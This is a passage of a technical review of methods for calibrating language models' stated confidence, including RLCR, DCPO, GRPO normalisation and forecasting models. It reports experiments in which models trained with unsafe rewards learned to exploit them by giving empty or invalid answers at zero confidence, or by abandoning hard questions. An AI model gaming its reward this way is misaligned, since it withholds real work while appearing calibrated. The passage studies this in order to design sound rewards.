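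Kim and Kang's results are harder to explain by imitation alone. They measured an AUROC of 0.702 for verbalized confidence, whereas numbers unrelated to the answers would score 0.5. Imitation might still explain this if people write more confidently about things they usually get right. A model that copied them closely would pick up some of that pattern and rank its answers better than chance.

In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) found that Gemma 3 27B represents confidence internally at the line break directly after its answer, before it writes its confidence. They copied the internal state at that line break from a low-confidence question into a high-confidence one, leaving the second question and its answer unchanged. The written confidence fell by more than it did after a swap between two high-confidence questions. The state also explained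 differences in written confidence that the answer's token probabilities did not.

The model appears to evaluate the particular answer, and its written confidence was reasonably good, with an ECE of 0.12 and an AUROC of 0.71. These results don't show how the model learned to do this, but they rule out the simplest version of the imitation view, in which the model adds a stock number regardless of the answer.

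In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) found that models contain well-calibrated information about whether an answer is right, but that it lies along a different internal direction from the one that controls the confidence they write. The two directions are almost perpendicular, with a cosine below 0.04 (identical directions would have a cosine of 1). Perpendicular directions can still carry related information, so the cosine alone doesn't prove that the written confidence is independent of the model's better internal estimate. But when Miao and Ungar read that estimate and adjusted the model's internal state to match it, the written confidence became much better calibrated, which shows that the model had not fully used the information it had.

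Most plausibly, therefore, a model evaluates its answer in some way and then expresses that evaluation on a scale learned largely from people's writing. This would explain why written confidence numbers can rank answers fairly well and still be far too high. The original explanation of token probabilities also needs correcting. They are learned from text, which is why every model that Gupta and colleagues tested favoured heads, but later training has changed them in instruction-tuned models.

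Base models would provide a cleaner test because their written percentages come from pretraining alone, but it is hard to get usable replies from them. When Kim and Kang asked five base models for an answer and a probability, three failed to follow the requested format so often that only 12% to 37% of their replies could be used.

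## Reinforcement learning on right and wrong answers

If a model's written percentages come largely from imitating people, the obvious way to correct them is to compare them with how often the model's answers are right. RLVR already checks every answer, so it provides the outcomes needed for this comparison. But its usual 0/1 reward doesn't depend on the confidence the model writes.

### Why a 0/1 reward does not teach calibration

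Under RLVR, a model whose answer has a 70% chance of being right earns 0.7 on average, whether it writes "70%" or "100%" after the answer. As *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) notes, nothing in this objective discourages confident errors. The reward also favours guessing, because a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing.

This reward does not keep token probabilities calibrated either. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2026) argues that the best possible model under this reward gives one correct response every time. That is slightly overstated, since any mixture of correct responses earns the same reward. But the model has no incentive to keep a mixture, and if it has become certain on its training questions, it will probably be certain on similar new ones, where it is wrong more often. When Ma and colleagues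 trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO, its average confidence on the 2024 AIME, a hard mathematics competition for American school students, rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98.

Whether RLVR makes calibration worse depends on the measure. When the model had to write a confidence with each answer, RLVR raised its accuracy over five mathematics tests from 46.4% to 57.4% and lowered its ECE from 0.435 to 0.372. The ECE fell only because the model was right more often, since its confidence had also risen. The AUROC dropped from 0.609 to 0.532, so the written confidence became almost useless for telling right answers from wrong ones.

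### Adding a Brier score to the reward

Damani and colleagues call their method RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. The model writes an answer and a confidence *q*, and a program sets *z* to 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The reward is correctness minus the Brier penalty:

R = z − (q − z)²

For an answer with a 70% chance of being right, the rewards are:

| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Average reward |
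|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.40 |
| 70% | 0.91 | −0.49 | 0.49 |
| 50% | 0.75 | −0.25 | 0.45 |
| 0% | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

In general, if the answer is right with probability *p*, the correctness term averages *p* and the expected Brier penalty is (q − p)² + p(1 − p). The expected reward is therefore

p − (q − p)² − p(1 − p) = p² − (q − p)²

The expected reward is highest when *q* equals *p*, where it is *p*². Because *p*² rises with *p*, the model should also choose the answer most likely to be right. When *q* equals *p*, an answer with a 60% chance of being right has an expected reward of 0.36, and one with a 50% chance has an expected reward of 0.25.

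The correctness term is essential. With the Brier penalty alone, a model that states its true probability p of being right has an expected reward of −p(1 − p), so it can get the top score of zero by giving an answer that is certainly wrong and stating 0%. When Damani and colleagues used this reward on a model already trained with RLVR, its accuracy fell to zero because it learned to give empty or trivial answers with zero confidence.

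RLCR also changes the difference in reward between right and wrong answers. Under RLVR, the difference is always 1. Under RLCR, a right answer earns 2*q* more than a wrong one given with the same stated confidence *q*, so the difference is 1.8 at 90% confidence but only 0.2 at 10%. RLCR therefore provides a weaker incentive to improve on questions where the model's confidence is already low.

### Why the log score fails

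The log score is proper too, but adding it to correctness gives a reward that a model can exploit. With honest confidence, the expected reward is

p + p log p + (1 − p) log(1 − p)

For an answer with a 50% chance of being right, the expected reward is 0.5 − 0.69, or about −0.19. An answer that is certain to be wrong, given with zero confidence, earns 0, which is better. Tan and colleagues calculate that an honest attempt has a higher expected reward than this only when its chance of success is above about 65%.

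They also prove a rule for avoiding the problem. The score must be proper, and at zero confidence a right answer must earn at least as much as a wrong one. RLCR barely meets the second condition, since both earn 0. The log score fails it because the penalty for being right at near-zero confidence has no limit, so no fixed reward for correctness can offset it. Doubling the weight of the Brier penalty also breaks the rule, because the expected reward becomes p(2p − 1), which is negative for any answer with a chance of being right between 0 and 50%.

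Damani and colleagues built a small task to test this. A model saw up to five draws from five options with unknown probabilities, then had to predict the next draw. It could also give an invalid answer with zero confidence. The model trained with the Brier score predicted 34.4% of the draws correctly, with an ECE of 0.02. The model trained with the log score learned to give the invalid answer nearly every time, so it was perfectly calibrated but predicted none of the draws correctly.

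On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from two paragraphs, the log score did little harm, with an accuracy of 59.5% compared with 62.1% for the Brier version. However, Damani and colleagues had often removed one or both of the necessary paragraphs from the training questions, while the questions in this test included both. A model that gave up only when information was missing would therefore still have scored well.

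Tan and colleagues did find models giving up selectively. They trained Qwen2.5-3B on a similar version of HotpotQA with missing paragraphs and split the accuracy by difficulty:

| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correctness and Brier score (RLCR) | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness and double-weight Brier score | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
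| Correctness and log score | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |

With the double-weight Brier score, the model lost about a sixth of its correct answers on easy questions and more than half on hard ones. This matches the theory, since giving up raises the expected reward only when the chance of success is low. Both unsafe rewards drove accuracy to almost zero on a set of difficult mathematics problems, but lowered it by about a point or less on the original HotpotQA. A developer who tried an unsafe reward on only one dataset could therefore easily conclude it was harmless.

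The log score can be made safe by reducing its weight. When Tan and colleagues lowered the weight to about 0.19, which in theory allows any confidence above 1/203, accuracy stayed close to that of the correctness-only model.

### RLCR on HotpotQA and mathematics

Damani and colleagues started their main experiments from the base model Qwen2.5-7B. In the first, they trained it on 20,000 HotpotQA questions. A third of the questions came with both paragraphs needed to answer them, a third with one and a third with neither. The model wrote its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of what might be wrong, and a confidence between 0 and 1. In the second experiment, they trained on 15,000 mathematics problems with numerical answers.

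The researchers compared RLCR with the base model, with RLVR, and with three ways of getting a confidence from the RLVR model's answers. The first was a classifier, a second 7-billion-parameter model trained on outcomes to predict whether an answer was right. The second was a probe, trained to make the same prediction by applying a linear formula to the RLVR model's internal state. The third averaged the probabilities of the answer's tokens.

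| Method | HotpotQA ECE | HotpotQA AUROC | Mathematics ECE | Mathematics AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, verbalized | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.39 | 0.56 |
| RLVR, verbalized | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.47 |
| RLVR, answer-token probability | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.26 | 0.52 |
| RLVR with probe | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.13 | 0.65 |
| RLVR with classifier (log score) | 0.07 | 0.66 | 0.10 | 0.78 |
| RLCR, verbalized | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.10 | 0.67 |

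RLCR reduced the ECE from 0.37 to 0.03 on HotpotQA and from 0.26 to 0.10 on mathematics. Accuracy was nearly the same as with RLVR, at 62.1% against 63.0% on HotpotQA and 72.7% against 72.9% on mathematics. (On other kinds of question RLCR's calibration was less good, with an average ECE of 0.21 for the HotpotQA model.)

The RLVR model was right 63% of the time on HotpotQA. Its ECE was 0.37, the same as its error rate, so it must have stated almost 100% confidence after nearly every answer. Its Brier score was also 0.37, exactly what a model gets if its stated confidence is always 100% and it is wrong 37% of the time. It was a weak baseline, though, because nobody had trained it to state a confidence. Damani and colleagues got the number by adding a sentence asking for one to the end of its response.

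On HotpotQA, the probabilities of its answer tokens still ranked answers slightly better than RLCR's written confidence did, with an AUROC of 0.72 against 0.69, but they were almost as overconfident as the model's own written confidence. The main comparison doesn't include token probabilities corrected with past outcomes, so it doesn't show that RLCR does better on HotpotQA than this method, which takes much less compute. On mathematics, the token probabilities were nearly useless for ranking answers, with an AUROC of 0.52, and the classifier ranked answers clearly better than RLCR.

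A low ECE also makes RLCR look more informative than it is. A model that always stated its overall accuracy of 62.1% on HotpotQA would have a Brier score of 0.235, compared with 0.21 for RLCR. When Damani and colleagues repeated the experiment with OLMo-2-7B, RLCR cut the ECE from 0.38 to 0.09, but its Brier score of 0.24 was no better than a constant forecast's. With Qwen3-8B, the ECE fell only from 0.36 to 0.23, and a constant forecast would have been better. Much of what these two models learned was to be less confident in general.

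The original Qwen2.5 model learned to use the whole range of confidence and to vary its confidence with the answer. When it gave several different answers to the same HotpotQA question, its confidences usually added up to about 100%, as they should when only one answer can be right.

Damani and colleagues also tested whether the written analysis or the reward improved calibration. Asking the RLVR model for the same analysis reduced its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34. Telling the RLCR model to skip the analysis raised its ECE from 0.03 to 0.09. Most of the gain therefore came from scoring the model's stated confidence during training.

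### Confidence values that a model rarely writes

Reinforcement learning can score only the numbers that a model writes. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, found that three models, including Qwen3-8B, wrote a confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of their responses before training. They prove that the expected update to each number is proportional to the probability that the model writes it. A model that almost always writes "95%" might therefore take a very long time to learn to write "30%" on hard questions, even if "30%" would earn a far better reward.

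During RLCR training, Qwen3-8B's ECE fell but its AUROC did not rise. Its accuracy was 39% lower on one mathematics test than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only about 10% lower. The final results were better. Over eight mathematics tests, the AUROC was 0.82 with RLCR and 0.73 with RLVR, so the model had learned to rank its answers somewhat better. Wang, Luo and colleagues raised the AUROC further by first fine-tuning the model to write a wider range of confidences.

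*ConfTuner* uses right and wrong outcomes without reinforcement learning. The model answers a question, and the method then reads the probability π_i that it would write each whole number *i* from 0 to 100 as its confidence. The loss is the Brier penalty averaged over all of these numbers:

Σ π_i (z − i/100)²

Each answer therefore gives information about every possible confidence, so training no longer depends on which number the model happens to write. On HotpotQA, the method lowered the ECE of Llama-3.1-8B from 0.48 to 0.04 and that of Ministral-8B from 0.68 to 0.10, but that of Qwen2.5-7B only from 0.63 to 0.42. It doesn't remove the difficulty that Wang, Luo and colleagues describe, because the update to each number is still proportional to the model's probability of writing it.

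### Does calibration cost accuracy?

In theory, a model that maximises RLCR's reward loses no accuracy. Ma and colleagues argue that in practice the two aims pull against each other. In their proof, a model's confidence *c* on a question is an average over its possible responses, and the more confident responses are more often right. An overconfident model can lower *c* by making its confident responses less likely, but this also removes right answers. With squared error, the overlap between the gradient for accuracy and the gradient for calibration is

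−2(c − p) × Cov(correctness, confidence)

which is negative whenever *c* is above the accuracy *p*.

This result depends on treating accuracy as a fixed target. A model with 90% confidence and 60% accuracy can also close the gap by getting more answers right. If the calibration gradient includes that effect, the covariance in the formula becomes the covariance minus p(1 − p). Since the covariance can't exceed p(1 − p), the overlap is never negative and the conflict disappears.

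The proof also doesn't apply to RLCR, which scores each answer against its own outcome. At 90% confidence, the Brier penalty is 0.01 for a right answer and 0.81 for a wrong one, so it widens the reward gap between them. The penalty narrows that gap only when confidence is below 50%, so any interference should appear mainly on questions where the model rates its answer as probably wrong.

Ma and colleagues' method, DCPO (decoupled calibration policy optimization), rewards parts of the response separately. The reasoning and answer tokens get the usual reward for correctness. The confidence tokens get a penalty based on how far the stated confidence is from a target. That target combines the answer's own outcome with the share of right answers among all the responses sampled for that question.

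Averaged over five mathematics tests, Qwen3-8B reached 60.4% accuracy when trained with GRPO, 56.5% with RLCR and 60.8% with DCPO. Its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.139 with RLCR and 0.128 with DCPO. But the GRPO model's accuracy was only 57.4% when it also had to state its confidence, so most of RLCR's apparent loss of accuracy occurs even without a calibration reward. DCPO's lead over RLCR is harder to explain this way, because both models stated their confidence.

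RLCR lost accuracy mainly on hard problems, as its reward formula would suggest. On MATH-500, an easier test, RLCR scored 90.2% and GRPO with a written confidence scored 88.0%. On the 2024 AIME, RLCR scored 32.8% and GRPO 40.0%. The AIME has only 30 problems a year, so this gap is about two problems.

Ma and colleagues also trained a version of DCPO without the separation. Accuracy fell from 60.8% to 57.3%, and ECE rose from 0.128 to 0.258. This is their most direct evidence for the separation, but DCPO measures distance by absolute error, which Tan and colleagues point out is not a proper score. If the target were each answer's own outcome, correctness minus absolute error would average q(2p − 1), where p is the chance that the answer is correct and q is the stated probability. A model with less than a 50% chance of being correct would then maximize its reward by stating 0%, and improving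 its answer would not increase that reward. Adding the group's accuracy to the target reduces this problem, but the experiment may still exaggerate the harm from combining correctness with a Brier score.

Damani and colleagues tried a different kind of separation, in which they took a finished RLVR model and applied the Brier reward only to its analysis and confidence. Accuracy stayed at 62.0% on HotpotQA and the ECE was fairly low, at 0.08, but the AUROC was just 0.53, compared with 0.69 for ordinary RLCR. They suggest that learning to answer and learning to judge the answers may help each other. But DCPO trains both at once, so this result isn't direct evidence against it.

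In *Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning*, Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2026) varied the weight of the Brier penalty and also found a trade-off. Calibration improved as accuracy fell, and no weight was reliably better on both. Their alternative stops the model's reasoning at several points and makes it answer immediately. They train a small probe to predict, from the model's internal state, how often those answers are right. The model earns extra reward when the probe's confidence is higher at points that usually lead to a right answer than at points that usually don't.

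On mathematics, accuracy was 62.1% with GRPO, 61.0% with RLCR and 61.8% with this method. The ECEs were 0.130, 0.189 and 0.091, respectively, but RLCR's is not comparable with the other two because it comes from written confidence, while they come from a probe trained on outcomes with the log score. RLCR's accuracy was only about one point lower than GRPO's. On the 2024 AIME the loss was 0.6 points, far less than Ma and colleagues found.

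Tan and colleagues conclude that safe rewards leave accuracy largely unchanged, but in their results it appears to fall slightly. They trained Qwen2.5-3B separately on four datasets and reported ten accuracies by difficulty. In nine of the ten, accuracy was 0.1 to 2.1 points lower with RLCR's reward than with the correctness-only reward. Another of their safe rewards, which punishes overconfidence more heavily, reduced accuracy on easy problems in the difficult mathematics set from 53.1% to 33.1%, so a reward with the right optimum can evidently still be hard to learn from.

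Two other groups reran RLVR and RLCR on mathematics. Lee and Lee (2026), in *RL-ARC*, found that RLCR lost accuracy on all three of their models, while Wang, Luo and colleagues found a small gain. All the figures below use written confidence:

| Experiment | Model | RLVR accuracy | RLCR accuracy | RLVR ECE | RLCR ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damani and colleagues, HotpotQA | Qwen2.5-7B | 63.0% | 62.1% | 0.37 | 0.03 |
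| Damani and colleagues, mathematics | Qwen2.5-7B | 72.9% | 72.7% | 0.26 | 0.10 |
| Ma and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | 57.4% | 56.5% | 0.37 | 0.14 |
| Lee and Lee | Qwen2.5-7B | 56.9% | 54.8% | 0.40 | 0.22 |
| Lee and Lee | Qwen3-8B | 66.6% | 66.0% | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| Lee and Lee | Llama-8B (distilled) | 59.5% | 52.1% | 0.35 | 0.29 |
| Wang, Luo and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | 64.2% | 65.3% | 0.32 | 0.14 |

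The ECE fell in every row, and in five of the seven the two accuracies were within about a point of each other. The clear exception is the distilled Llama model, which had been trained to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1. Its accuracy fell by more than seven points, while its ECE improved only modestly. Lee and Lee recovered more than half of that loss by also having the model state its confidence in its reasoning, and penalising answers whose confidence did not match it.

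Damani and colleagues found a loss of 0.2 points and Lee and Lee found a loss of 2, although both groups trained Qwen2.5-7B on problems from the same mathematics collection. Lee and Lee's tests included the AIME and another competition, so harder questions could again explain the difference. Nobody has tested directly whether RLCR's weaker reward at low confidence is the cause.

The trade-off between accuracy and calibration is probably avoidable. Ma and colleagues found that DCPO matched GRPO's accuracy, and Wang, Luo and colleagues measured accuracy of 64.7% with DCPO and 64.2% with RLVR. In *Calibration-Aware Policy Optimization for Reasoning LLMs*, Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026) changed how GRPO weights its responses so that training also rewards ranking right answers above wrong ones. Their 1.5-billion-parameter model was at least about as accurate as with GRPO, and its calibration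 improved by up to 15%.

### Supervised fine-tuning against RLVR

SFT on correct answers uses the same outcomes as RLVR but applies the log score to the token probabilities. Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, compared the two methods on multiple-choice questions about common sense and on deciding whether a prompt is safe. They trained three Qwen3 models on 500 examples of each task. As confidence they used the probability of the decision token, the single token that gives the model's choice. The results for the largest model, Qwen3-8B, were:

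| Training | Common sense: accuracy | ECE | Safety: accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.5% | 0.168 | 81.8% | 0.173 |
| SFT | 81.3% | 0.060 | 88.1% | 0.039 |
| RLVR (GRPO) | 83.8% | 0.148 | 88.8% | 0.107 |

Across all the models and tests, RLVR was about three points more accurate than SFT, but SFT was much better calibrated. RLVR's small improvements in ECE came mostly from its higher accuracy, since the smallest model still gave nearly all its choices a probability close to 1.

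Besides being trained differently, the RLVR models reasoned before answering, while the SFT models answered immediately. Nakkiran and colleagues' theory predicts good calibration for immediate answers trained with the log score, but makes no such prediction for answers given after reasoning. The difference in calibration could therefore come from the reasoning as much as from the reward.

Yaldiz and colleagues attribute the problem to the reasoning. Before any training, they sampled 64 responses to each question and looked at the decision tokens. Depending on the model and task, between 95% and almost 100% of these tokens had a probability above 0.99, whether or not the decision was right. Reinforcement learning therefore had hardly any cautious decisions to reinforce, even if the reward had favoured them.

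They then replaced the model's reasoning on one question with its reasoning from another, where it had reached a different decision. The model switched to the new decision in 92% to 100% of cases, and the probability of that decision was usually still close to 1. The decision token apparently just copies the conclusion of the reasoning. Its probability measures how clearly the text points to that conclusion rather than how likely the conclusion is to be right.

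This would also explain why answer-token probabilities were useless in Damani and colleagues' mathematics experiment, where the reasoning normally ends with the number that the model then repeats. The explanation fits their HotpotQA result less well, because token probabilities ranked answers better than RLCR did there. Even when the model only copies the answer from its reasoning, its uncertainty may still show in how often separate attempts reach different conclusions, which sampling agreement can measure.

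Yaldiz and colleagues remedy this by training the decision token separately. Its target is a probability of 1 for the chosen option if the decision is right, and an equal probability for every option if it is wrong. The remaining tokens get the usual GRPO training. For Qwen3-8B, this lowered the ECE from 0.148 to 0.106 on common sense and from 0.107 to 0.071 on safety, while accuracy fell by 1.4 and 0.3 points.

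However, these targets can't fully calibrate the model. Suppose the reasoning leads to the correct one of two options 70% of the time. The decision token's target is 1 in those cases and 0.5 in the others, an average of 0.85, so a model that learned the targets perfectly would still be overconfident by 15 points. Training the token on the correct option in every case would lower the average to 0.70, but the model would sometimes choose an option that its reasoning had rejected, which Yaldiz and colleagues wanted to avoid.

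## Training on the outcomes of chance events

A 70% forecast of rain may be right even if the day stays dry, whereas a wrong answer to a mathematics problem is always a mistake. A model trained on the outcomes of chance events therefore has to learn the right probability from rewards that are often higher for a wrong one.

### Coins that came out too biased

Coins make a clean test because the experimenter sets the true probability. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned two older OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, on single flips of four invented coins. Each example was a few lines of Python code that flipped a coin, followed by the result, and none stated a probability. Two coins were fair, one favoured heads, and one favoured tails by the same amount. In the training data, the favoured side came up 70% of the time for half of the fine-tuned models and 80% for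 the other half.

The models were trained on 1,500 examples for each coin, with four passes through the data. That should have been plenty, since about 122 flips are enough to tell a 70% coin from an 80% coin nine times in ten.

The models learned which side each coin favoured but exaggerated the bias. Their token probabilities averaged about 82% for a side that came up 70% of the time, and about 97% for a side that came up 80% of the time.

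This is odd, because SFT uses the log score, which gives the lowest expected penalty when the forecast equals the true probability. For an 80% coin, the expected penalty is 0.50 at a forecast of 80%, 0.69 at 50% and 0.73 at 97%, so the models would have done better by ignoring the bias and forecasting 50%. Memorising doesn't explain it either. The same code appeared many times with both results in the right proportions, so a model that had memorised the dataset would still have given 80%.

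Treutlein and colleagues suggest two possible causes of the exaggeration. Earlier training on human preferences may have made the models tend to put nearly all their probability on one answer, or OpenAI's fine-tuning service, whose details are not public, may do something other than minimise the log penalty. Both causes are specific to these models and this service, so the exaggeration is weak evidence about outcome feedback in general.

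The models' written answers also reflected some of what they had learned. GPT-4 could usually tell which way a coin was biased and bet accordingly. Identifying the exact size of the bias was much harder. When asked whether a coin's bias was 0.7 or 0.8, every model leaned towards 0.8, though the ones trained on 0.8 coins leaned more strongly. GPT-3.5 learned more from training on outcomes than from having them in its prompt. With up to 200 of the training examples in the prompt, it learned almost nothing about the coins, although it had to answer without any reasoning.

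### One reward and four training algorithms

In reinforcement learning, the choice of algorithm can matter as much as the score. Bereket and Leskovec rewarded every model with the log score of its forecast and changed only the algorithm that turned rewards into updates:

- **PPO** (proximal policy optimization) trains a second network to predict the reward and subtracts that prediction from the actual reward.
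- **RLOO** (REINFORCE leave-one-out) subtracts the average reward of the other answers to the same question.
- **GRPO** subtracts the average reward of the whole group and divides by the group's standard deviation.
- **GRPO without normalisation** subtracts the average but skips the division.

The first experiment involved no language. It used 10,000 made-up yes-or-no questions in 20 categories. Each category had a random rate of "yes" between 0 and 100%, and each answer was drawn at that rate. The "model" was a table of adjustable numbers that picked a forecast from 1% to 99% for each category.

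In the second experiment, Qwen3-4B predicted the results of real gene experiments. Biologists had used the gene-editing tool CRISPR to turn down about 2,000 genes, one at a time, and measured how the cells changed. The prompt named one gene and listed 15 other genes that mark a pattern of cell activity. The model gave the probability, from 1% to 99%, that turning down the gene would strongly affect the pattern. The test used genes that were not in the training data.

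| Algorithm | Made-up questions: ECE | AUROC | Gene experiments: ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 0.75 | 0.292 | 0.69 |
| GRPO without normalisation | 0.002 | 0.82 | 0.036 | 0.72 |
| RLOO | 0.002 | 0.82 | 0.040 | 0.72 |
| PPO | 0.005 | 0.82 | 0.038 | 0.72 |

(AUROC here is the chance that an event that happened had a higher forecast than one that didn't.)

On the made-up questions, the model trained with standard GRPO learned to forecast 99% for every category with a true rate above 50% and 1% for every category below it. Such forecasts should produce an ECE close to the reported 0.239, because true rates spread evenly between 50% and 100% average 75%, which is 24 points below 99%. The AUROC fell because categories with true rates of 55% and 95% got the same forecast.

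A developer who looked only at accuracy would have missed all of this. If a forecast above 50% counts as "yes", each of the four algorithms was right about 75% of the time on the made-up questions and 67% or 68% on the gene experiments.

PPO and GRPO usually also limit, or clip, how far one batch of answers can change the model. Bereket and Leskovec tested whether this limit could cause the problem. On the made-up questions, removing it did not help standard GRPO, and the three other algorithms still had an ECE of 0.008 or below with a very tight limit.

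In the gene experiment, the GRPO figures come from late in training, after the reward on validation data had started to fall, so stopping earlier would have given a smaller error. The dataset also had equal numbers of strong effects and clear non-effects, although strong effects are rare in reality. If only 5% of real cases were strong effects, a case that should get a probability of 50% in this dataset should get about 5% in the laboratory. A model that is well calibrated on this dataset would therefore need a correction for the base rate to stay calibrated outside it.

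### Why the division rewards overconfidence

Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening, and the model writes two forecasts for it, 60% and 90%. The 60% forecast is closer to the true probability, and its average log score is better by 0.13. But the 90% forecast scores better whenever the event happens, which is 70% of the time.

| | Event happens (70%) | Event doesn't happen (30%) | Average |
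|---|---|---|---|
| Log score of the 60% forecast | −0.51 | −0.92 | −0.63 |
| Log score of the 90% forecast | −0.11 | −2.30 | −0.76 |
| Update for 90%, average subtracted | +0.20 | −0.69 | −0.07 |
| Update for 90%, also divided by the standard deviation | +1 | −1 | +0.40 |

The 90% forecast usually scores slightly better than the 60% forecast but occasionally scores much worse. Subtracting the group's average preserves the sizes of these differences, so on average training makes the 90% forecast less likely, as it should. But it would take about 155 such events for the 60% forecast's advantage to reach twice its standard error.

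*When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that in a group of two, dividing by the standard deviation leaves only the sign of the difference between the rewards, so every win counts the same. Training then reinforces the 90% forecast in 70% of cases and the 60% forecast in 30%. The higher forecast would also win 70% of the time with 95% against 90%, or 99% against 95%. For any event with a chance above 50%, the higher of two forecasts wins more often than it loses, so the forecasts keep rising until they reach the highest number allowed.

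Larger groups keep some information about size, but the bias remains. Bereket and Leskovec show that, for a large group, the average update for a forecast is approximately

p(r₁ − μ₁)/σ₁ + (1 − p)(r₀ − μ₀)/σ₀

Here r₁ is the forecast's score if the event happens, and μ₁ and σ₁ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's scores in that case. The symbols with a 0 are the same quantities when the event doesn't happen. The update would be correct without the two standard deviations. When most forecasts are above 50%, the scores are more spread out if the event doesn't happen, so σ₀ is larger than σ₁ and the penalty for overconfidence gets too little weight.

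The size of the error is easy to work out when the forecasts lie close together around some value *q*. Under any smooth proper score, σ₀/σ₁ is then about q/(1 − q), and training pulls the forecasts towards a false target whose odds are the true odds multiplied by the odds of the current forecast:

target odds = p/(1 − p) × q/(1 − q)

If the true chance is 70% and the forecasts are around 70%, the target is 84%. Once the forecasts reach 84%, the target is 93%, and so on. The target matches the true chance only when the forecasts are around 50%, and the forecasts can settle short of the extremes only if the true chance is exactly 50%. This explains why every category in the first experiment ended up at 1% or 99%, and it supports Bereket and Leskovec's suspicion that changing the score would not help. They calculated the updates for the Brier score and found the same pattern.

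Normalisation does less damage when a question has a fixed answer. A given answer to a mathematics problem always gets the same mark, so dividing by the standard deviation mostly changes how much the problem counts. With a chance event, the standard deviation depends on what happened, so dividing by it gives the two outcomes different weights.

Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaBet*, extend the analysis to events with more than two possible outcomes. They find that the division can flatten forecasts or move probability from one outcome to another, rather than always making forecasts overconfident. This can happen for a while even with two outcomes. If the true chance is 70% and the forecasts are around 30%, the formula gives a target of 50%, which is too low.

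They did see overconfidence in practice. They trained GLM-4.5-Air, a model with 106 billion parameters, on real events with and without the division, once with the Brier score as the reward and once with the log score. In both cases, the division made the Brier and log scores steadily worse during training, while the outcome the model rated most likely was right about as often as before. Most of the damage was to calibration rather than to the model's ability to separate likely events from unlikely ones. The gene experiments showed the same pattern with a much smaller model and a different kind of question.

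### Forecasters trained on real events

Real events are harder to learn from than made-up questions because each happens only once, so the model has to learn from events that merely resemble each other. Levy's attempt to train on outcomes alone failed, but three experiments by overlapping teams at the company Lightning Rod Labs succeeded.

In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 that had learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's answers. They used 10,000 yes-or-no questions from Polymarket and about 100,000 more generated by a program. The model read news headlines from before the forecast date and wrote a probability, and its reward was the negative Brier score. *Future-as-Label* used fewer questions, all generated from news articles, and a log-score reward. It tested its model on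 similar generated questions and on 293 questions that people had written for the forecasting site Metaculus.

In the third experiment, *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) trained OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b with five proper scores. The table includes the results for the Brier and log scores. All the trained models in the table used GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation.

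| Experiment | Training questions | Reward | Test questions | Brier score, before and after | ECE, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turtel, Franklin and colleagues | about 110,000 | Brier | 1,265 (Polymarket) | 0.215 → 0.192 | 0.089 → 0.054 |
| *Future-as-Label* | 5,120 | log | 293 (Metaculus) | 0.247 → 0.179 | 0.218 → 0.104 |
| *Future-as-Label* | 5,120 | log | 500 (generated) | 0.243 → 0.198 | 0.173 → 0.060 |
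| Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues | 7,076 | Brier | 965 (generated) | 0.186 → 0.165 | 0.110 → 0.057 |
| Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues | 7,076 | log | 965 (generated) | 0.186 → 0.165 | 0.110 → 0.043 |

Both measures improved in every row, and the ECE fell by about 40% to 65%. These are verbalized probabilities, so outcome feedback can improve the numbers a model writes when the reward scores them.

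Averaging out noise does not fully explain the improvement from training. In *Future-as-Label*, taking the median of seven forecasts from the untrained model barely changed its Brier score and made its ECE slightly worse. The trained model also beat an untrained model from the same family with about seven times as many parameters.

Training made these models much better calibrated but only slightly better at telling which events would happen. In the data of Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 28.5% of the test events happened, so a model that always gave this base rate as its forecast would have a Brier score of 0.204. The untrained model already did better, at 0.186, and the trained models did better still. But AUROC, which measures how well a model separates events that happen from those that don't, rose only from 0.725 to 0.751 with the Brier reward and to 0.741 with the log reward.

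The results on the generated questions in *Future-as-Label* are more open to doubt. The untrained model's Brier score of 0.243 was hardly better than the 0.25 it would have got by answering 50% every time. If about 28% of the events happened, as in the later dataset built by the same procedure, a constant forecast of 28% would have scored about 0.20, almost the same as the trained model. Much of the improvement could then come from learning that most events asked about don't happen. This is useful to learn, but stating the base rate in the prompt might teach the model this with less compute.

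*AlphaBet* separates the effect of the articles a model finds from the effect of how it uses them. Ye, Zhang and colleagues trained GLM-4.5-Air on 1,028 Polymarket events to search dated news articles and then forecast. Training lowered its Brier score from 0.731 to 0.626 on the 230 events from *Forecast-Dojo*, many of which have more than two possible outcomes. When both models read identical articles, the trained model scored better than the original by about 0.06. Giving either model the trained model's articles instead of the original's improved its score by only 0.011 to 0.016. Without any articles, the trained model was still better by 0.035, more than half of its advantage with identical articles, which again suggests that it had better general expectations. The rest of that advantage seems to come from better reading.

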